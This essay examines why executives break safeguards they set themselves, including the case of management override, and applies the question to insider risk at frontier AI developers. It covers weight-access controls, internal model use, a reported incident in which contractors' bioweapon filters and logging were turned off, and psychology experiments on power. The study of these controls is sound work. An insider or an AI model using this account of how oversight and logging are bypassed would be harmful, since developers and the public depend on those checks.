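# Why leaders break their own safeguards, and what it means for insider risk at AI developers

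## What counts as breaking one's own safeguard

Organisations use safeguards such as written rules, approval steps and technical blocks to keep people from doing harm with the access their jobs give them. Most safeguards also bind the people who wrote them, and those people sometimes break them. In an ordinary case, the chief operating officer of a mid-sized company approves a ban on consumer chatbots because staff have been pasting confidential text into these outside services. Late one night a month later, she pastes a draft board paper into one of the banned chatbots and asks for a shorter version. The chatbot improves the paper, and nobody notices that she broke the ban, which remains in force.

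Security staff call the tool in her browser "shadow AI", meaning AI that people use for work without their employer's approval. There is less agreement on a name for what she did. The name matters more at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the model itself may be at risk there.

### Four acts that look alike

The executive circumvented a safeguard, because the ban was still in force and nobody had recorded an exception for her. It was circumvention whatever her reasons were, and even though she had signed the ban herself.

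Suppose instead that she had written to the head of security that afternoon, asked to use the chatbot for this one paper, and received a dated reply allowing it until Friday. That would be an exception, which is a recorded permission to depart from a safeguard in a stated case. The same text would still reach the same outside server, but the head of security would have had a chance to refuse, and an auditor could later find the permission and read its limits.

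Real exceptions are harder to classify. In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, which CISA's parent department blocked for most employees at the time. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that Gottumukkala had personally asked for special permission soon after arriving, and that security sensors flagged the uploads in August. The agency responded, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*, that the director had permission, with departmental controls in place, and that the use was "short-term and limited". Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary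 Committee, then wrote to ask what the permission covered and how the tool was actually used. The answer determines the classification, because uploads within the permission fall under an exception, perhaps an unwise one, while any that went beyond it were circumvention.

The executive can also lawfully go back to the committee that issued the ban and persuade it to let senior staff use chatbots for board papers. This is a revision, a change to the safeguard made through the authority that issued it. Once it takes effect, her late-night paste does not break the safeguard. A revision can remove far more protection than an exception, because the exception lapses on Friday and the revision covers everyone it names until somebody reverses it. The lost protection also won't appear in a count of violations.

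AI developers often revise their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to hold against "sophisticated insiders". The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Neither change was a violation, whatever its merits.

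Whether an act counts as a breach also depends on the rule in force at the time. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. The delay was still a breach of the old rule, though a trivial one that the company judged to pose minimal risk.

Suppose the company enforces its ban with a filter that blocks chatbot sites on every laptop. The executive phones the administrator, who works for her, and tells him to exempt her laptop and not to log the change. Auditors call this management override. The filter still blocks everyone else, so it would probably pass if an auditor tested a sample of laptops the following week. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard for auditors of US public companies, describes managers who defeat "controls that otherwise may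 appear to be operating effectively", sometimes by ordering or asking employees to help. Because override can take unpredictable forms, auditors must run separate procedures aimed at it even when the controls look sound. These include examining journal entries for signs of manipulation.

Override is, strictly speaking, a kind of circumvention, since the ban is in force and nobody has recorded an exception. It needs a separate name because it works through authority over the people who run the control, and because it leaves intact the evidence that the control works.

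In all four versions the chatbot company ends up with the board paper, so the loss of confidentiality is the same. Circumvention and override are violations because one person has made a decision about the company's risk that belonged to the company. With an exception or a revision, the company makes that decision itself, though it may still decide badly. The distinction is less clear when the same person requests and approves the exception. If the executive may waive the ban on her own authority, a one-line note in her own files formally counts as an exception but gives the company very little of the benefit exceptions are meant to provide.

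### Insiders and their motives

The executive is a rule-setter, meaning a person with authority to write, approve or waive a safeguard that also binds them. A privileged insider is an employee, executive or contractor whose legitimate access could do serious damage if misused. Chief executives tend to be both, but many people are only one. An engineer who maintains the servers that host a model is a privileged insider but sets no rules, while a non-executive director may vote on the rules without having a login.

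Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access causes harm, whether intentionally or through carelessness. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, which includes all current and former staff. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The broader definition suits rule-setters better, because it allows a company to treat its chief executive as a source of risk without accusing them of wrongdoing. Martin and Mercer also report that most known insiders became harmful only after joining, so checks at hiring can address only part of the risk.

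Insiders have different motives, which call for different defences. A malicious insider steals or sabotages for gain, out of grievance, or on behalf of a foreign state. A careless insider might leave a storage device on a train. A well-meaning insider, such as the executive with her board paper, knows the rule and deliberately breaks it, believing the organisation will be better off.

The executive does not fit well into standard classifications. CISA describes intentional threats as actions for personal benefit or to settle a grievance, and accidental ones as mistakes, and she fits neither description. That leaves negligence, which CISA lists as unintentional even though it says negligent insiders generally know the policies and "choose to ignore them". *Malicious Insider Threats*, a summary of the research, divides non-malicious harm into honest mistakes, which better training or procedures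 may prevent, and negligence, which better worker engagement may deter. It is hard to see either remedy working on the executive, since she knows the procedure from having approved it and is already among the most engaged people in the building.

This group matters most for understanding why leaders break their own safeguards, because personnel security mainly looks for something else. The leader who pasted a draft into the chatbot would pass a background check. If asked about it, she would truthfully say that the board needed a readable paper by morning. Fraud is far more serious than pasting a draft, but the PCAOB makes the related point that even otherwise honest people can commit it under enough pressure, and that the stronger the pressure, the more easily they rationalise it.

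Malicious insiders can still do more harm than well-meaning ones. Martin and Mercer see the greatest potential for harm in people recruited and directed by a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state. But the two problems are connected, because an unlogged exemption that a well-meaning executive arranges for herself is also open to anyone who steals her password.

### The safeguards a frontier developer applies to its own people

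Much of a frontier developer's value is in its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which an insider could copy. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing such models at hundreds of millions of dollars and records no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Some developers have committed to securing weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and cites advice from the research organisation RAND to reduce the number of people with access.

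In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of staff access to a model: sending it questions, training it further and reaching its weights. They want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people have each level. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for protecting model weights, noting that many of its planned security measures were already in place. Under these plans, nobody keeps permanent, high-level access. An employee who needs the weights gives a justification, confirms the request on a hardware device, waits for another employee's approval and then gets temporary access with the fewest permissions needed. The company also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

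Access logs record who opened what, and when. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets out a plan to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders".

That policy is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published account of which risks trigger which safeguards. It lists thresholds and attaches protections to each. One threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy also commits the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Some developers add a release review board, which must approve a model before it goes to customers. OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether particular models needed such a board's approval.

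Staff use a model inside the company well before any customer does, so a release review comes late for them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launch, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safeguards during this period of internal use, because neither their reputation with customers nor the quality of a product depends on those safeguards. Access might extend to the whole company, to chosen teams or only to the chief executive. The paper proposes a written internal usage policy setting out who may use a model and for what, with a dedicated board to oversee it. Laws in California and New York now require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use.

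Usage rules matter most for "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, because an employee with access to such a model does not need to trick it. Developers have good reasons to keep these models. For instance, Anthropic gave one to participants in a virology trial to measure what the model could contribute without refusing.

Exemptions for internal work can also spread without anyone deciding to break a rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off weapons filters and logging on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. This was an error that doesn't fit any of the four acts well, but it removed more protection than most violations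 could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions new controls against a similar error, in which employees accidentally run AI agents with weaker safeguards.

### Who can say no

Nearly every one of these safeguards depends on a person who can refuse. A log only helps if someone reads it and acts on it, and a colleague must be willing to turn down a request for the weights. This person often reports to the rule-setter. The administrator who ran the chatbot filter could have refused the executive, but the executive also decides his pay. People can still refuse someone they report to, but they take a personal risk by doing so.

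Splitting an approval between two people helps, but somebody still has to administer the system that requires both approvals, and that person has a manager too. A company can't give every administrator a veto over its chief executive, because somebody has to make the final decision. Anthropic states openly that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs its safety framework, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and a separate oversight trust are told afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The board must also approve changes to the framework. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and when a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member. The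 framework's governance section doesn't include the same requirement for reports about the chief executive.

The same document sets a stricter standard for the stage at which AI can automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that controls at that stage be strong enough to restrict insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal usage rules. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

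## Theories of why people in authority break their own rules

The executive who pasted her board paper into a banned chatbot had approved the ban herself, so she can't have broken it out of ignorance. Economists, security researchers, criminologists, psychologists and auditors have all proposed explanations that might cover her case. Only the psychologists' and auditors' explanations are specifically about people in power. The other three are about offenders or employees in general, so any conclusion about senior people has to be inferred from the mechanisms they describe.

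### Weighing the gain against the penalty

Deterrence theory treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the average benefit across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He meant it to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder, and it extends easily to company rules.

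The person starts with the gain from the offence, Y, which includes psychological satisfaction as well as money. She then considers the probability of punishment, p, and the punishment's equivalent in money, f. If the company punishes her she ends up with Y − f, and otherwise she keeps all of Y. Her expected utility is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For someone indifferent to risk, utility is simply proportional to money, and the expression reduces to Y − pf. If complying would bring her nothing extra, she breaks the rule whenever Y is greater than pf, or in words, whenever the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the penalty.

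In Becker's theory, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. Seniority would therefore matter only if it changed the gain from a violation, the chance of detection or the penalty. The gain is larger for senior people because an hour they save by breaking a rule is worth more to the company. Detection probably becomes less likely with rank, because the people who would notice a violation report to the person committing it. The penalty could be larger or smaller, since a chief executive has more pay and reputation to lose but a company is slower to dismiss one. Deterrence theory therefore predicts more violations at the top only if the larger gains and lower risk of detection outweigh any increase in the penalty.

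The obvious remedies are to make punishment more likely or more severe. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that probability matters more, and adds that none of the prominent theories explain why. The simplified formula doesn't explain it either, because doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. A practical reason to prefer detection for leaders is that a company can write a harsh penalty into its policy and never apply it to the person who runs the company.

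A gentler remedy in Becker's framework is to raise the income people can earn legally, which reduces their incentive to offend. An approved chatbot that works as well as the banned one has a similar effect, because it gives the executive a good alternative to breaking the rule. Because enforcement costs money, Becker looked for the level that minimises the combined cost of offences and enforcement, even if some offences remain. A company might sensibly tolerate some pasting of board papers into the banned chatbot while spending heavily to stop anyone from copying a model's weights.

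### Running out of effort

Most of the gain from breaking many workplace rules is the trouble it saves. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The decision depended on the actual and anticipated costs and benefits to the employee, and on the employee's view of the costs and benefits to the organisation. The researchers found that people follow security practices up to a threshold, after which their compliance falls off. They concluded that organisations should manage this limited willingness to comply like a financial budget.

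Each security task uses up some of this budget. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the research, Sasse lists the burdens as mental and physical effort, delay, and having to restart an interrupted task. She adds that the load builds up from one task to the next, and that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one. Her examples include half an hour a day spent logging in, and workers who used toy dipping birds to stop their screens from locking.

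The load accumulates, so a person may break a rule that isn't especially burdensome simply because she meets it after her patience has run out. If the executive had already dealt with two expired passwords and a failed login that evening, the compliance budget would help explain why she ignored a ban she might have respected in the morning. In Becker's simplified formula, those earlier annoyances matter only if they change what she expects to gain or lose from this one act. The two ideas are compatible, though. Fallon, Morales and Casey describe work in progress on a game-theoretic model that uses a compliance budget to represent the trade-off between the burdens and benefits of complying.

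It is unclear how this applies to senior people. *Human factors* (2009), on the blog Pelican Crossing, relays Sasse's point that security burdens weigh more heavily on some people, and at some times, than others. Executives are short of time, but they also have assistants who can absorb some of the work. The blog's example is someone who logs on to six machines with six passwords and must change each one monthly, which seems more typical of an engineer than a chief executive. The theory predicts violations wherever the burden is heaviest relative to a person's patience, which is hard to judge from rank.

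The remedy is to make compliance easier and to save people's limited effort for the rules that matter most. Better approved tools are a good way to do this. Some oversight would backfire. For example, requiring the executive to fill in a form before every use of a chatbot would use up the effort she has for following rules. Having somebody else collect and review logs would add little to her work.

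This evidence comes largely from what employees told interviewers. A larger interview study, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed 126 employees' reasons for not complying and also pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work, so the finding is not limited to the 17 people in the smaller study. But both studies share a weakness, because people explaining why they broke a rule have good reason to blame the rule.

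### Excuses that suspend guilt

In criminology, neutralization theory holds that many offenders still accept the rules they break, because they find a reason why the rule doesn't apply to the case at hand. Siponen and Vance, in *Neutralization* (2010), applied the theory to employees who violate information security policies.

A person who believes in a rule ordinarily feels guilty about breaking it. Before she breaks it, she adopts a justification that suspends the guilt and makes the threatened punishment seem less relevant to her. Afterwards she can still believe in the rule and even enforce it against other people. Researchers have catalogued the usual justifications. The executive could tell herself that the chatbot company will never look at her draft (denial of injury), that the board must have a readable paper by morning (defence of necessity), or that fifteen years of careful work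 entitle her to one lapse (the "metaphor of the ledger", in which good deeds offset bad ones).

Siponen and Vance tested these excuses alongside the sanctions that deterrence theory emphasises, and found that neutralization was an important factor in whether employees intended to violate policy. They measured intention by describing a character who breaks a rule and asking respondents how likely they would be to do the same. This is weaker evidence than observed behaviour. People who are relaxed about security in general might both endorse the excuses and say they would break the rule, even if the excuses had no effect on their intentions. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, which extends the research to future auditors, points out that the sanctions in such studies are typically moderate and wouldn't end a career. The excuses might not be enough to overcome the fear of a severe penalty such as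 prison.

Neutralization theory has no separate account of leaders, but leaders seem to have more believable excuses. An executive is responsible for the company's success, so she can plead necessity more convincingly than a junior analyst can, both to herself and to others. She also knows why the rule exists, which makes it easier to conclude that its purpose doesn't apply in a particular case. The PCAOB describes similar reasoning by managers who misstate accounts, who may regard a misstatement as an aggressive reading of complex rules, or as a temporary one that they will correct when results improve.

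If people break rules largely because they can excuse it to themselves, harsher penalties will deter them less than hoped, because they have already persuaded themselves that the penalty is meant for somebody else. Removing the excuses would be more useful. A company could tell staff exactly what a chatbot provider may do with the text they enter, which would make it harder to claim that sharing it does no harm (the "denial of injury"). It could also decide on requests for exceptions within an hour, even at night, so that nobody could plausibly say there was no time to ask.

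### Power that loosens restraint

The theories so far apply the same psychology to everyone, but some psychologists argue that power itself changes how people think and act. Guinote's (2016) review of this research revisits an influential 2003 theory that explains the change through two opposing tendencies, approach and inhibition.

Power gives people more rewards and more freedom from interference. According to the theory, these conditions activate approach, the tendency to pursue what one wants. People without power face more threats, punishment and social constraint, which activate inhibition. A powerful person therefore notices what she might gain and pays less attention to what might go wrong. She also thinks about other people more automatically and acts with less restraint. The theory explicitly predicts that power makes socially inappropriate behaviour more likely.

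The theory of approach and inhibition and deterrence theory make different predictions. Suppose a manager and an analyst would gain the same amount from a violation and face the same penalty and risk of detection. Becker's model of deterrence gives no reason to expect them to behave differently unless they differ in their attitude to risk or other preferences. The theory of approach and inhibition predicts that the manager is more likely to break the rule. Researchers can test this in the laboratory by assigning power at random.

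The prediction is about power, which doesn't always match rank. According to the theory, accountability and the stability of the hierarchy also influence the effect. A chief executive who expects hard questions from her board may be more inhibited than a department head whom nobody questions. The theory concerns power over other people, so it gives no reason to think that an engineer who has access to a model's weights but no subordinates has lost any self-restraint.

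One rival account is Guinote's own earlier theory that power focuses people more narrowly on whatever goal they are pursuing at the time. This would often favour rule-breaking, since leaders usually have a deadline in mind. But a leader preoccupied with preventing a leak might follow the security rules more strictly than her staff do.

Accountability should reduce powerful people's loss of restraint, so the natural remedy is to make them explain themselves to someone they can't overrule. Better tools would reduce the temptation in a particular case but wouldn't change the underlying loss of restraint.

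### Authority over the control itself

Auditors' doctrine of management override starts from the fact that managers design and run the controls meant to constrain them. Of the theories here, it deals least with what goes on in a leader's mind. In Morrow's *Achilles' heel*, the chair of a company's audit committee (the board members who oversee its financial reporting) is stunned to learn that revenue may have been overstated even though management and the auditors had both signed off on the controls. The title comes from 2005 guidance by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), *Management override of internal controls*, whose subtitle calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention".

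The PCAOB describes three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to rationalise the act. Most employees would have to find a gap in the controls to get the opportunity, but managers can create the opportunity themselves by overriding a control. They can then conceal the fraud by forging documents or arranging for several people to give the auditor the same misleading explanation. An auditor who has done the job properly may still conclude that a control worked when it didn't.

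For this reason auditors must consider the risk of override even when they trust the managers concerned. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a companion to its fraud standard, requires auditors to include override among the fraud risks they identify, and its guidance covers companies of every size. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that apply in many other countries. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to test for override regardless of how they assess the risk. The IAASB also warns that an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees.

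Auditors check for override under these standards because managers are able to override controls, so the standards are not strong evidence that override is common. The ability to override controls grows with seniority. A system administrator may be able to switch off a log as easily as a chief executive can have it switched off, but the administrator usually can't order colleagues to keep quiet about it.

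The remedy is an independent check done whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Auditors look for accounting entries made by people who don't normally make them, entries posted at the end of a period with little explanation, and suspiciously round numbers. They compare last year's estimates with what actually happened, to see whether management's judgment was biased in its own favor. They ask whether large and unusual transactions had a real business purpose. The IAASB requires some unpredictability in the choice of tests, so that managers can't prepare for them. When auditors find evidence of fraud involving senior management, the PCAOB has them report it directly to the audit committee, whereas they can report a minor theft by a junior employee to an appropriate level of management.

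The PCAOB adds that controls over management override may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers carry out more of the controls themselves, and suggests closer oversight by the audit committee as one solution. The same concern would apply to an AI developer whose founders still approve access requests. The doctrine transfers less well to an executive who uses a chatbot on her own phone. A false revenue figure has to pass through the company's accounts at some point, where an auditor can look for it, but her chatbot use leaves no entry in the company's records.

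### Where the predictions part

A single violation can fit all five explanations. The executive may have been tired, had a good excuse, felt sure of herself, expected no penalty, and had an administrator who would exempt her laptop if she asked. The explanations differ more on who is likely to break rules and what would prevent it.

| Explanation | Why the rule gets broken | What changes with seniority | Favoured remedy |
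|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The gain exceeds the expected penalty | More violations if gains rise or detection falls, unless penalties keep pace | More detection, higher penalties, better permitted alternatives |
| Compliance budget | The effort of complying has used up the person's patience | No steady trend, since workload matters more than rank | Fewer and easier rules, better approved tools |
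| Neutralization | An excuse suspends guilt | Probably more violations, because leaders' excuses are more plausible | Rebutting excuses, fast exceptions |
| Power | Attention to rewards weakens restraint | More violations with more power, fewer under accountability | Answering to someone the leader can't overrule |
| Management override | Authority over a control lets a manager defeat it | Greater ability, with no claim about frequency | Independent checks that report to the board |

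Some theories in the table support better tools, and others support closer checking of leaders. Only deterrence theory puts the two on a common scale, so its arithmetic is useful for seeing how they interact.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. An employee and an executive are tempted to use a banned chatbot, and both would face a $5,000 penalty if caught. The employee would save $180 worth of time and has a 10% chance of being caught. The executive would save $1,800 worth because her time is far more valuable. Her chance of being caught is 2% because few people check on her. Each breaks the rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

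| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $180 | 10% | $500 | Complies |
| Executive | $1,800 | 2% | $100 | Breaks the rule |
| Executive with better approved tools | $180 | 2% | $100 | Breaks the rule |
| Executive with more detection | $1,800 | 40% | $2,000 | Complies |
| Executive with better tools and slightly more detection | $180 | 4% | $200 | Complies |

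The better tools remove 90% of the executive's gain from using the banned chatbot, but she still uses it because the remaining $180 is more than the $100 she expects to lose. Raising the chance of detection to 4% as well would stop her. Without the better tools, it would have to be 40%, which could mean reviewing a large share of what she does.

The chance of detection needed to stop someone is the gain divided by the penalty. For the executive this is 36%, so even checking her as often as the employee, at 10%, would not change her decision. Better tools lower this to 3.6%, and their main value in this example is that a modest amount of checking becomes enough. Punishment alone would be unrealistic, since at 2% detection the penalty would have to exceed $90,000.

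These results depend heavily on the starting figures. If the executive's original gain had been $900, the same tools would have cut it to $90, less than the $100 expected penalty, and would have been enough on their own. The calculation shows that good tools can fail when the chance of detection is very low, but not how often they do.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that the executive knows she is breaking a rule, but real rules are often unclear. A ban on "consumer chatbots" may or may not cover an AI feature inside a program the company already licenses. An executive who honestly thinks the rule allows the feature has no reason to consider the penalty. More detection would affect her only after someone told her she was wrong, so she needs a clearer rule. Vague wording also helps people who would rather not know whether they are breaking a rule, since they can choose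 the convenient reading and defend it later.

The model also leaves out people who break rules because they sincerely think they have a better way to protect the company, since it treats a violation as a private gain at the company's expense. In 118 interviews at a large multinational, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) found that employees who cared about security, but thought they couldn't comply with the official policy, devised alternatives that suited their work better. The paper calls this "shadow security". A leader who wrote the policy may have even more confidence in her own version. A fine is unlikely to change her mind, but a colleague with the standing to disagree might. Sometimes she will be right, and then the company should revise the rule.

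Finally, the $5,000 penalty leaves out the harm to the executive's reputation from being named in a written finding. Becker's formula can include this harm, because he defines punishment by its equivalent in money. If being named before the board would do the equivalent of another $100,000 in damage to her reputation, then even a 2% chance of detection would carry an expected cost of $2,100, and she would comply without better tools or more frequent checks. But the fear of being logged might also discourage her from asking for an exception, which creates a record too, or lead her to paste the board paper into the chatbot from her own phone.

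## Experiments on power and rule-breaking

If a company found that its senior people broke more rules than their staff, it still wouldn't know whether power had changed them or whether it had promoted people who were already more willing to break rules. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning power at random, because the powerful and powerless groups then start with roughly the same mix of personalities. Most of the experiments below test whether power weakens self-restraint. The early ones seemed to confirm that it does, but later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on circumstances.

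### Strict with others, lenient with themselves

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) ran the experiments closest to an executive breaking her own ban, reported in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*. They define hypocrisy as failing to follow one's own stated moral rules, so a person who cheats and expects everyone else to cheat is not a hypocrite. They proposed that power makes people stricter about others' conduct and laxer about their own.

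In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students with an average age of 19 sat in closed cubicles and wrote about a time when they had either high or low power. Half of them then rated how acceptable it is to over-report travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in private and reported the result, which decided how many tickets they would get in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Honest rolls average about 50, so a group that reports a much higher average must include some cheats, though nobody can tell who they are.

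Students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if power made no difference). Among the students who judged expenses, those who had recalled having power were stricter, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.08). The combined pattern accounted for about 12% of the variation that the study's other factors didn't explain (an effect size of 0.12). But each of the four groups had only about 15 students, and the researchers never observed anyone condemn cheating and then cheat, because different students did the judging and the rolling.

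The other four experiments measured opinions rather than behaviour. Students read about a minor offence and rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how acceptable it would be for other people to commit it or for they themselves to do so, with each student rating only one of the two. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some students power by making them prime minister in a simulated government, with control over others who played civil servants. The third used the writing task again, and the fourth used a word-search puzzle meant to bring power to mind without the students noticing. Together, these three experiments had 172 participants.

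The fifth experiment, with 105 students, changed the writing task so that some students wrote about a position of power or powerlessness they felt they deserved, and others about one they felt they didn't deserve. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

| Offence | Source of power | Powerful, own act | Powerful, others' act | Powerless, own act | Powerless, others' act |
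|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late | Role in a simulation | 7.6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Not declaring extra income | Writing task | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Keeping a stolen bike | Word puzzle | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Keeping a stolen bike | Writing task, deserved position | 6.9 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Keeping a stolen bike | Writing task, undeserved position | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

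In the first four rows, powerful students excused themselves more readily than they excused other people. The effect of power on this double standard ranged in size from 0.09 to 0.18 in the first three rows, although the speeding result narrowly missed statistical significance. The speeding experiment also offers little evidence that power makes people laxer, because powerful and powerless students rated their own speeding fairly similarly. Most of the difference in the double standard came from powerful students judging others more harshly.

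None of the five experiments included a neutral group. In two of them, the powerless students were significantly harder on themselves than on other people, so part of the difference between the powerful and powerless groups may come from powerlessness making people unusually strict with themselves. Most of an executive's staff are neither powerful nor powerless in this sense, so the experiments can't show how she would compare with them.

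The last row shows the reversal, in which students who recalled power they didn't deserve judged themselves more harshly than they judged others (p = 0.01). Lammers and colleagues suggest that people who think they have earned their position feel entitled to bend the rules a little. If they are right, company founders would be at particular risk, because few people have a better claim to have earned their authority. But with about 13 students in each group, the experiment is weak evidence for any conclusion about founders.

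### The Stapel inquiry

Tilburg University dismissed Diederik Stapel, the paper's second author, in 2011 for inventing data. Three committees, one for each university where he had worked, then examined everything he had published. Levelt (2013), who coordinated the inquiry, reports that 55 of Stapel's 137 publications were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

The Levelt Committee's final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), lists the papers that the Tilburg committee examined and marks with an asterisk each one in which it had determined fraud. The hypocrisy paper has no asterisk. A single fabricated experiment was enough for an asterisk, so the committee did not establish fabrication in any of the paper's five experiments. This does not show that the data are genuine, because the committee required proof of fraud beyond reasonable doubt and had data for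 only 38 of the 46 experimental articles it assessed.

Who collected the data matters because Stapel often gave his co-authors invented results. The committee did mark another paper by Lammers and Stapel, on racial bias in legal decisions, with an asterisk, and noted that Stapel had supposedly gathered the data from judges himself. The list gives such details only for fraudulent papers, so it doesn't show who ran the hypocrisy experiments. The committees interviewed Lammers, and the inquiry concluded that none of Stapel's co-authors had been complicit in his fraud.

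The results look unlike Stapel's known inventions. The Levelt Committee describes fabricated papers with implausibly large effects, some explaining 85% or even 95% of the variation. The effects in the hypocrisy paper are far smaller, and several comparisons fall just short of significance. However, readers would also see five small experiments that all support the hypothesis, often narrowly, if researchers had left unsuccessful ones unpublished. The accepted manuscript is also careless in places. For two experiments, the text and the table give different degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants.

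Nothing in the inquiry justifies discarding the paper, but it needs support from research in which Stapel had no part.

### The dispute over recalled power

Asking people to write about a time when they had power became a popular method after a 2003 experiment, in which people who had done so were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces. The method is a form of priming, which means activating an idea to try to influence what people do next. By 2012 many psychologists doubted that such effects were real. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned of "a train wreck looming" in an open email to his colleagues.

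Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, make a separate objection that writing about power gives participants a clue to the study's topic, so they may behave as they think powerful people are supposed to. Giving participants the role of manager or subordinate creates the same problem. The objection therefore applies to at least four of the five hypocrisy experiments, but probably not to the one that used a word puzzle.

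Lammers and Galinsky, with two new co-authors, argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) that the method works when people can easily recall a time when they had power. Someone who struggles to do so may conclude that she has little power, and the exercise may then have no effect or the opposite one. Replications could therefore fail simply because their participants found the task harder.

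One of their experiments reused the speeding question with 100 Americans recruited online. Recalling power had no significant overall effect on how acceptable participants found speeding. Among those who found the memory easy to retrieve, recalling power raised acceptance by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who found it hard, acceptance fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar in an experiment on disobeying a landlord's request to move out.

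This defence has a weakness, because the researchers didn't control who found the memory easy to recall, and they asked about ease only after participants had answered the question about speeding. People with real authority at work might recall power more easily and also feel freer to speed, for reasons unrelated to the writing task. A further experiment addressed this by randomly assigning 202 people to recall either two memories or eight, which is harder. But it measured how confident people felt, so the evidence that ease of recall affects unethical behaviour is still only correlational. The explanation could also excuse almost any failed replication that didn't measure ease of recall.

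At best, the recall method affects only some people. A better test would give participants actual power over somebody else, with real money at stake.

### More followers or more options

In their experiment, Giurge and colleagues separated the number of people a leader has power over from her discretion to impose her will on them, two things that usually come together in a senior job. They randomly made 177 business students leaders of either one or three fellow students in the same room, and gave each leader either three or four ways to divide a sum of money. Everyone sat apart and made their choices on paper, so followers didn't know who their leader was.

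By default, a leader received €11 and each follower €9.50. The leader could give up 50 cents to raise each follower's payment by €1, or take an extra €2.50, which cost her followers €3 in total. Leaders with four options could also take an extra €7.50, which cost their followers €9 in total. If a leader with only one follower chose this option, that follower received 50 cents.

Among the leaders whose data the researchers analysed, 19 of the 76 with three options (25%) made a selfish choice, compared with 37 of the 73 with four options (51%). Having three followers instead of one had no direct effect on selfishness. It did lower leaders' scores on a test of moral reasoning, which measures how much weight people give to principles such as justice. The evidence that these lower scores made leaders more selfish is only suggestive. An earlier experiment with the same design, by Bendahan and colleagues,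 found that leaders with both more followers and more options took more for themselves.

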